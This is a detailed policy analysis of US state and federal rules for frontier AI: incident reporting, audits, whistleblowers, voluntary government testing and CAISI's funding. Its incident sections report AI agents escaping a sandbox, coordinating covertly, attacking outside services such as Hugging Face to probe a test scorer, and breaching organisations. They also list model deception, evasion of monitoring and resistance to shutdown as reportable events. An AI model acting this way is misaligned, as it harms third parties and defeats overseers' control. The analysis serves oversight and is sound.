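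California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from their own internal use of models. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of that internal risk every three months, or on another schedule they agree with the state. Only officials with a specific need to know may see these reports, according to the statute's text on the legal database Counsel Stack.

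The same office must hear about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of its discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. SB 53 counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- somebody gains access to model weights, alters them or copies them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
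- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition (also on Counsel Stack) covers only certain conduct by a model, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. So if a model escapes and nobody is hurt, the developer usually has to report it only if the deception clause applies.

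SB 53 does not require an independent audit. A large developer must explain in its framework how it uses outside assessors, but it could comply by saying that it rarely uses them. The law's whistleblower protections cover staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities or a manager about a breach of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer whose job is to make training faster could fall outside this protection, although that engineer may know the most about how far automation has gone. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep the person who used it informed.

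New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, now resembles California's SB 53. The amended text on the New York State Senate's website uses nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk but sets a much shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. An earlier Senate text had a broader trigger, covering certain incidents, including autonomous behaviour by a model, if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Moving closer to California's law made compliance simpler for companies that operate in both states, but it also narrowed the range of incidents they would have to report to New York.

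Illinois has since joined them with SB 315, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) groups with SB 53 and RAISE as a closely related frontier-safety law. In Utah, a Republican bill, HB 286, would have required incident reports within 15 days and let whistleblowers sue, but it died in the state senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

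### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. They later split it up, and its rules for frontier models became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. They introduced that bill on 23 July with four co-sponsors, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it. The dollar thresholds cover the previous 36 months.

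| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with over 10^26 operations | Incident reports; a public report on each model at release |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Published risk framework; regular summaries of internal risk; yearly compliance audit; registration |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

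The bill uses SB 53's four kinds of incident but drops the requirement of death or injury for two of them, theft of model weights and loss of control. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it had happened. The confidential report would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and would have to state whether the incident involved internal use of a model. If lives were at imminent risk, the developer would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement.

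Large developers would also send a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use at least every three months, unless they agreed another schedule with the Under Secretary. This is the closest the July bill comes to requiring a report on automated research, but it falls well short of one. A company could conclude that its internal use posed little risk of causing 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage and send a summary saying so. The bill would not require it to state what share of its research AI led, how it divided its compute or how much planted sabotage its monitors caught.

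Licensed verifiers might find out more than the yearly compliance audit, which checks whether a company follows its own framework. A company with an undemanding framework could pass that audit easily. A verifier would judge whether the framework, monitoring and safeguards were good enough, and could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. It would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The company would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven days to give an opinion on that explanation.

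If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final order after 90 days, though the Secretary could renew a final order based on a new finding.

A verifier would judge safeguards adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a standard loose enough that two competent verifiers could easily disagree. The company would also choose and pay its verifier. To address this, the bill provides for licensing, conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, on whether verifiers remain independent of the industry.

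Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. Hiring one could therefore take about eighteen months, even if Commerce issued a suitable licence the day its rules came out. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every seven months, it would grow about sixfold in that time.

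The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If better methods, which automated research might produce, allow a company to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover that model.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a shorter bill on 25 June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) sets no compute threshold. Commerce would have 180 days to decide which models and developers to cover, giving particular weight to what the models can do. A covered developer would then have seven days to report:

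- attempts by a model to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access;
- theft of model weights, or a credible attempt at it;
- capabilities that could seriously help cyberattacks or the development of weapons, including biological ones;
- evidence that a model can materially accelerate or automate AI research;
- near misses, in which only luck or somebody else's action prevented one of the above.

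Commerce could add to the list. It would have 48 hours to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about any report showing an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The bill sets a 30-day limit for other cases, but its literal wording applies that limit only to follow-up reports.

Only one trigger in the two House bills, as introduced, explicitly covers automation, and it has a large loophole. It applies only when a model shows the ability "when unprompted", but research models almost always work from a prompt, even on the 26% of AI research work that Anthropic says Claude leads. On a literal reading, a company could automate nearly all of its research without having to report it. The developer must also know or reasonably believe that the development could have serious implications for national security or public safety, which gives its lawyers a second argument for not reporting.

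Congress could fix this by deleting two words. A harder problem is that automation tends to rise gradually, while a duty triggered by a single piece of "evidence" is better suited to sudden events. Regularly reported figures would show a trend that no single incident report would reveal.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can tell officials what their company has misjudged or chosen not to report. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists whistleblower protections among the main frontier provisions of the June discussion draft. The FRONTIER Act, which came out of that draft in July, has no section on them.

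A separate Senate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would fill the gap by forbidding employers to retaliate against people who report AI security weaknesses or violations to federal officials, to Congress or inside the company. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, led a companion bill in the House. An employee who lost a job for reporting could complain to the Labor Department and go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and employers could not make staff waive these rights by contract.

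The definition of a violation matters most for automated research, because no federal law limits such research. An employee who saw a company let AI agents train the next model with almost no checks might have no breach of law to report. The bill also covers a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. That helps if the danger is visible, but someone worried about a general loss of oversight could find it hard to show that the danger was specific.

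The Institute for Progress was still asking Congress to legislate whistleblower protections in August 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident under each regime

OpenAI's July break-in is a good test because it was serious, involved an unreleased model and caused no reported physical injuries.

OpenAI was running a cyber evaluation, a test of how well its models can hack. According to IFP, the agents broke out of an internal sandbox, took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mostly an attempt to learn how the test's scorer worked.

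The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. It said so publicly within days. The incident deadlines run from discovery, so the table counts them from 20 July. It shows the deadlines that would have applied if each bill had already been fully in force.

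| Regime | Who would have heard | Latest date | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California Office of Emergency Services | 4 August | Only if the deception clause fits |
| RAISE Act | New York State | 23 July | No; not yet in force |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce, and state attorneys general who had opted in | 23 July | Yes, if the escape was a "loss of control" |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Secretary of Commerce | 27 July | Very probably |
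| AI Incident Reporting Act | Congressional leaders | 29 July, if OpenAI reported on the last day | Only if a risk of serious harm was imminent or ongoing |
| 2024 BIS proposal | BIS | Autumn, through quarterly notices and questions | Only if BIS asked the right question |

IFP claims that neither SB 53 nor RAISE would have required disclosure. This is clearly right for New York's RAISE, which had not taken effect in July 2026. The claim is harder to assess for California's SB 53. Its clauses on stolen weights and loss of control cover only incidents that cause death or injury. Its clause on materialised catastrophic risk covers only harm from a risk on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. None of these three clauses covers what OpenAI and METR reported.

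The remaining possible ground for a reporting duty is deception. OpenAI could argue that breaking out of a sandbox is hacking, not deceit, and that doing so to inspect a scorer did not show materially increased catastrophic risk. California could answer that the agents deceived OpenAI by coordinating on an unsanctioned board while it believed they were isolated, and that the law's definition of catastrophic risk lists unsupervised cyberattacks among the kinds of conduct it covers. The exception for tests would not settle the dispute, because OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking, not deception. IFP's reading is more likely, but California has a respectable case under the text.

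SB 53 might have produced some information later, because OpenAI would have sent its next quarterly summary of internal risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services by the autumn. OpenAI could hardly have left the incident out of an honest assessment, but the summary only has to cover the assessments, so it would not have had to describe what happened.

The federal bills cover the incident more easily. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post by someone who disclaims legal expertise, interprets the FRONTIER Act as requiring a report whenever a model breaks out of its sandbox. That is a natural reading, since the clause on loss of control applies even when no harm occurs and has no exception for tests. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a company might claim that it had kept control if it could still shut the agents down.

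Moran's bill lists unauthorised access to systems. It exempts behaviour that a developer elicits solely through a test designed for that purpose, but only if the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in real use. OpenAI would have struggled to show by 27 July that this second condition was met.

OpenAI made its public statement by the earliest of these dates, so a legal duty would not have brought the news out much sooner. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to speak. If the agents had stopped after seizing OpenAI's own cluster, there would have been no outside victim to notice, and only a legal duty would have obliged the company to tell anyone.

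A 72-hour reporting limit does not cover the time before a company discovers what its models have done, which can be months. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Rules on containing models would act earlier than a report could. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, responded to the OpenAI incident by asking for new language on containment in the bill, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).

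### Burden and under-reporting

Companies object to the work that reporting takes, especially if many governments want different forms. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. About $561 billion of it is projected extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate covers state AI laws of every kind, so it can't be used to estimate what a few frontier developers would spend on incident reports.

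The federal bills try to limit the burden in different ways. The FRONTIER Act reserves its most burdensome duties for companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. Moran's bill would have Commerce consult developers and other experts when it sets its thresholds. His office described this as a way to avoid unnecessary burdens on the industry, in a press release summarised in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Consultation may produce workable rules, but it also gives the regulated companies a say in whom the law covers.

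Vague definitions can lead companies to report too much or too little. *Congress moves at tech pace* remarks that no networked environment is ever completely secure, so a cautious company may report every small escape and make the serious ones hard to spot. Whether the agency could read all those reports would depend on its staff. A less cautious company may decide that it never lost control and has nothing to report. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a different proposal, cites a discouraging precedent in Congress's 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure. Four years after the law passed, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

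Fines would do little to deter the largest companies. The FRONTIER Act would fine a company up to $1 million a day for withholding a report, or up to $30 million for 30 days. Every company in the Act's top tier has revenue of more than $5 billion over three years, so a $30 million fine would be less than 0.6% of that revenue. Moran's bill would double the daily maximum to $2 million.

A better way to address under-reporting is to give officials other ways to learn about incidents. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public file incident reports, so Hugging Face could have filed one itself. Verifiers with access to internal records might find an incident that management had missed. Moran's bill would give Commerce power to demand records and summon witnesses. It would also make honest reporting less risky for companies, because nobody could use a report as evidence against the company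 that filed it, and governments could not use the information to regulate the company or bring an enforcement case against it.

Because of this protection, an agency that learned from several reports that a whole class of safeguards was failing might face a legal fight before it could use those reports to write a rule for the companies concerned. Officials could still act on a report to deal with a risk to public safety, and a court could still hold a company liable on evidence from elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act's reporting section has no comparable limits on how officials use reports, so officials have more freedom to act but companies have more reason to withhold information.

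### Leaks

An incident report may explain how a model defeated a company's monitoring or how someone nearly stole the model's weights, and a foreign intelligence service would want that information. Collecting these reports from every frontier developer in one office would make that office a valuable target.

Both bills require Commerce to protect the information it receives. Moran's bill exempts reports from freedom-of-information requests. The FRONTIER Act exempts only material submitted under its verification section, including verifiers' assessments. Incident reports fall under a different section, which limits access to staff with a need to know but contains no exemption, though existing exemptions for trade secrets might still protect some of them. The July bill would also send incident reports to any state attorney general who opts in. This would give states a part in enforcement,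 but it would also put copies in more offices, some of which may have little experience with secrets of this kind.

The risk is a reason to minimize technical detail in the reports and to secure the office that holds them. It is a weaker reason to have no reports, because the company's servers already hold the same secrets, and in July its own models broke out onto one of its clusters.

### Preemption and the November rewrite

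Preemption, the power of federal law to override state law, has been more disputed than any reporting deadline. The June discussion draft would have imposed a three-year ban on state laws about how companies build AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the ban.

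The July version of the FRONTIER Act was narrower. It would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still have protected minors, regulated the people who use AI and enforced their general laws. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office defended this in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* as one national standard in place of a patchwork of state laws.

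For incident reports, that trade looked good for safety in the short run. A federal duty to report any loss of control within 72 hours is stronger than California's, which allows 15 days and requires an injury. But if the federal definition later proved too narrow, or "loss of control" came to mean very little, no state could improve on it, and any fix would have to wait for Congress.

Only Congress can make that trade securely. President Trump's December 2025 order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that some of those laws conflict with federal rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission can cancel state law, according to *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast,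 2026).

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, on 17 September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought the whole AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December. Accounts from 29 November and 1 December describe a rewrite of the bill but mention no hearing or vote. On 19 November, after the Democrats' election victory, Trahan released a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

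The new version matters more for automated research. According to Politico's account, which Lau and colleagues summarise, companies would have to report more kinds of safety incident and face audits and disclosure duties on recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build new models with few people involved. This would be the first time the federal bill named the subject. How much officials would learn depends on wording nobody outside Trahan's circle had seen, including whether companies must report regular figures or only announce that they have passed some threshold.

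A federal floor would also be hard to apply, because someone would have to decide which law is "more protective" when, for example, one state has a shorter deadline but a narrower definition of an incident. Companies would still have to follow differing state laws, which they wanted to avoid. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

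Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors of all three bills will have to reintroduce them. Moran will do so as co-chair of a new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose members plan to help investigate AI incidents and advise Congress on them. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 votes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The White House asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and a bill that leaves stricter state laws in force differs considerably from that. Trahan may be able to pass her version in the House without Obernolte, but she will probably need Republicans like him to make it law.

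## Voluntary access to models and companies

Until Congress passes a law, federal officials who want to examine an unreleased model mostly have to ask its developer. In 2026 they could do this through a testing agreement with CAISI or a confidential review that President Trump ordered in June. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, where they could see how the companies use AI in their own research.

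### How a CAISI test works

The process starts when a developer signs an agreement with CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic first did so in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them on 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their deals to match the administration's priorities. Meta was not among the five.

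The developer then gives CAISI access to an unreleased model, often with its safeguards (the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests) reduced or removed. If a model with its safeguards on refuses to write an attack on a power station's software, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have written one. With the safeguards off, the tester can find out. This matters because users often find ways around refusals, and a thief who copies the model weights can remove the safeguards.

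CAISI's tests focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), the interagency taskforce that CAISI leads. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where evaluators can use material too sensitive to send to a company. CAISI can assess a model again after its release.

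The developer can use the results to fix problems, and the government learns more about what American models can do. NIST mentions no power to delay a release if the results are bad. CAISI had stopped publishing its findings by August, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, so the public may learn nothing about the results.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that had not yet been released. The total does not show how long the evaluators had with each model, or whether any developer changed its plans because of what they found.

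Such a test can show officials only part of what they need to know about automated AI research. CAISI could give an unreleased model research tasks, such as reproducing a paper's results, and learn how well it does them, but not how many copies the company runs, what they work on or who checks the output. The company also chooses which models to submit, and it has little reason to submit a research prototype it does not plan to release, like the one involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

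Even a thorough test may not predict how a model behaves in use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the test setting (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford, said that results become more variable as testing moves from a single model to a larger system, and then to many agents. This makes automated research especially difficult to test. Anthropic has tens of thousands of agents at work at once, and testing one copy alone would show little about how they behave together.

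### The June order and the unpublished framework

In early May the White House was reportedly considering a mandatory review of models before release. The idea was a response to Anthropic's Mythos, which selected partners had received in April so they could strengthen their cyber defences before its wider release. A draft order that month would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Trump called off a planned signing, saying he did not want to slow innovation.

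He signed a voluntary version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop classified benchmarks for models' advanced cyber capabilities.
2. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
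3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
4. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use their early access to help protect critical infrastructure.

The order also rules out using any of this to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

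The review fits cybersecurity much better than automated research. Because the benchmarks measure only cyber skill, a model that was excellent at designing training runs but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the definition. The access period starts at most 30 days before a planned release to partners, so a company could use a model internally for a year before the period began. Because there is no minimum, a company could also comply by granting access for only an afternoon. The third step lets officials look at models still in development, but only if the company asks them to.

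The agencies had 60 days to design the framework, so it was due on 1 August. A White House official confirmed that it was final and that companies would come in to discuss it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 3 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, and no release appears to have been announced by early December.

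CBS News added that neither the companies nor the administration had to publish the results of a review or say who had taken part. Sam Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive". Outsiders cannot check whether "productive" means that Astra did well, did badly and was improved, or went through without delay.

Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret. A developer that knew them could train a model to do well or badly on them, and the questions might help attackers. But officials could still publish how long reviews last, what happens after a worrying result and how many models have been reviewed. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has asked the White House to release the framework.

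Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" and points to the substantial machinery it sets up. Companies may also find it hard to refuse in practice. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons, and that same summer the government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models. Companies that need officials' goodwill are more likely to take part. But when the rules are secret, a company that has fallen out with the administration cannot easily tell whether officials are treating it like other companies.

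### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence asks companies to check themselves. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed the one-page document with Trump on 29 September 2026. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes four layers of control. The companies agreed on dates for these layers at a meeting with the administration on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

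| Layer | What the company undertakes | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from gaining unintended access to systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Make sure the controls work and fix any problems | 31 December 2026 |
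| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the team and the auditor and receive their reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The first layer is broader than the June order because it covers training as well as deployment, so it could apply to models a company never releases. But automated research is not among the dangers it lists, so a company could meet every commitment without measuring how much of its research is done by AI.

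Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* pointed out that the Accord does not explain how the outside reviews should work. Reports from the four layers go to a committee of the company's own board, which also reviews compliance under the December statement. The statement has companies hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the first auditors may have little to audit against. Trump calls the Accord "morally binding", but the document suggests only that putting it into law may make sense "over time".

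The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A company's lawyers could advise it to share less with its rivals than the Accord provides for.

Ten days after the signing, the administration took a firmer line on incidents. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported that Anthropic had told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. The White House's Super Intelligence Force responded that all AI companies now had a national security obligation to tell the government about such incidents and fix them. Its statement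 named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The obligation may be as hard to enforce as the Accord.

### Government staff and embedded evaluators

An outsider has to spend time inside a company to learn how it does its research. The Institute for Progress has proposed posting government staff to frontier developers. Dario Amodei instead pledged that Anthropic would take in "embedded evaluators", who work inside a company but for an outside organisation, and OpenAI soon made the same pledge.

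Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. They could watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models. The first evaluators will come from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture.

Evaluators with that access could check many of the figures that a pre-release test misses. To check Anthropic's automation index, for instance, they could draw a few hundred of the underlying tasks at random, interview the people who worked on them, and regrade the tasks by hand. They could sit in on the meeting that approves a large training run and see whether anyone questions the plan a model has drafted. They could measure for themselves how often the company's monitors catch planted sabotage. They could also track changes over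 several months, which a single test before release can't do.

Government staff could learn much the same information but use it differently. Those with security clearances could compare what they saw with intelligence on foreign attempts to steal model weights. An official who saw something alarming could brief an agency the same day, without negotiating over a public report. If an official were posted at each developer, the agency could compare the officials' observations, which no single company can do.

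Employees might also be safer talking to an official. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if it passed, would protect reports to federal officials, but it might not cover conversations with private evaluators.

But the government would have to find people who can follow frontier research and persuade them to work for government pay. Companies may also be more guarded around officials, because what an official sees informally could end up in an enforcement case. Posted staff who hope to work for the company later may be tempted to overlook problems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts some of these risks when it stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, but its inspectors have a legal right to enter, while a company that hosts officials by invitation would have far more control over the posting.

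Evaluators from specialist nonprofits such as METR already have much of the technical skill and can tell the public what they find, but they cannot order a company to do anything. They would work well alongside government officials, who would handle secrets and urgent warnings while the evaluators publish. For now, only the arrangement for embedded evaluators is backed by a pledge from the companies.

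### How a company can narrow access

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives an idea of what access is like in practice. The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data, and OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have written their report without those transcripts.

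OpenAI then redacted nonpublic information from the report. METR and Redwood told Reuters that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they praised the access they eventually had. They also acknowledged that they had worried, while drafting and redacting, about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its wording, even if no company threatens it.

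Control over publication has been the most disputed point. Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", but two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October. Anthropic disputed that this was generally true, saying that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over whole reports, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

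Some protection for trade secrets is reasonable. An evaluator who sees how one company trains its models could carry that knowledge to a rival, so the companies have discussed having employees watch evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. But staff may be less frank with evaluators when a colleague is watching, and evaluators limited to one company cannot compare it with another.

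Accenture also has a financial conflict of interest, because Anthropic will pay it directly and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter setting minimum conditions for evaluators, including independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. The evaluators who wrote it also argue that nobody should evaluate a developer with which they have other significant business, a standard Accenture would struggle to meet. Anthropic is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding. This would remove the conflict, but the nonprofits are small and would have to find the money.

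An evaluator's access is also less useful if staff are afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says it remains committed to embedding evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak up. Even if OpenAI's account is right, that fear could keep an embedded evaluator from learning what a pledge of employee-like access is meant to let them learn.

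Finally, a company can end the arrangement by letting its contract lapse, for example when its chief executive changes or a stock market listing approaches. No law requires it to explain why.

### Self-policing and its critics

The administration's first argument for leaving companies in charge is speed. The June order attributes American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to the government's refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Many in the White House believe the United States must stay ahead of China. Trump has also praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

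Voluntary arrangements have had some success. Five developers give CAISI early access to models though no law requires it, and OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate an embarrassing failure. The poor state of evaluation science is another argument against legislating now, since a law could require companies to spend years running tests that predict little.

Critics answer that companies should not write their own rules when others bear much of the risk. CNBC reports that they compare this to asking the biggest banks to protect the public from a financial crisis, or letting drug companies sell medicines without approval. AP contrasts AI with cars, which government researchers crash-test before publishing the results. Independent testing is just as necessary for AI models, but it is harder because a car is a fairly stable product, while a model's behaviour changes with its tools and instructions.

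The incentives also work against voluntary access. The press may report the failures of a company that lets evaluators in just before it goes public, while a rival that refuses avoids the embarrassment. This conflicts with IFP's criterion that a measure should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. Pressure from customers and investors may offset some of the disadvantage, but only if they can tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one.

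The administration's best argument for voluntary access is that the science is immature. That supports flexible testing methods, but not letting companies decide whether outsiders get access at all. Congress could require access and let evaluators choose the tests, much as the FRONTIER Act would for the largest developers. The law would still need a competent agency to receive the findings, and it could slow companies down if evaluators took too long. These problems are easier to limit, through deadlines and confidentiality rules in the statute, than the risk under voluntary access that a developer withdraws its consent just when its research becomes most automated.

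## The federal testing centre and its place in government

CAISI would be largely responsible for interpreting what companies disclose. Its staff include Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that many people rank them among the strongest technical talent in Washington. But CAISI has only 20 to 30 staff, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration.

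### What $10 million buys

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI had about $15 million to spend that year because it also received a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, spread over 2025 and 2026. The loan covered spending only through September 2026, so CAISI's budget falls by a third unless somebody replaces that money.

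In a costing written before its August report, IFP estimated what CAISI would need to carry out every job that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives it. The method is simple enough to reproduce. IFP started from $195,200, the top salary on the general federal pay scale, and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover benefits and NIST's internal costs. It added 10% for other overheads. On top of that total it added 10% for outside contracts and 8% for compute:

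$195,200 × 1.8 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $456,000 per post.

IFP's headline figures of $84 million and 184 staff give the same cost per post. At that cost, $10 million pays for about 22 people, close to the number CAISI has. The table applies this cost to the other budgets that officials, lawmakers and think tanks have suggested.

| Budget | Dollars a year | Posts at $456,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | $10 million | 22 |
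| The same with the loan | $15 million | 33 |
| H.R. 9363, a House bill | $20 million | 44 |
| The president's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | 59 |
| America First Policy Institute | $50–100 million | 110–219 |
| IFP | $84 million | 184 |
| Representative Jay Obernolte's estimate | about $100 million | 219 |

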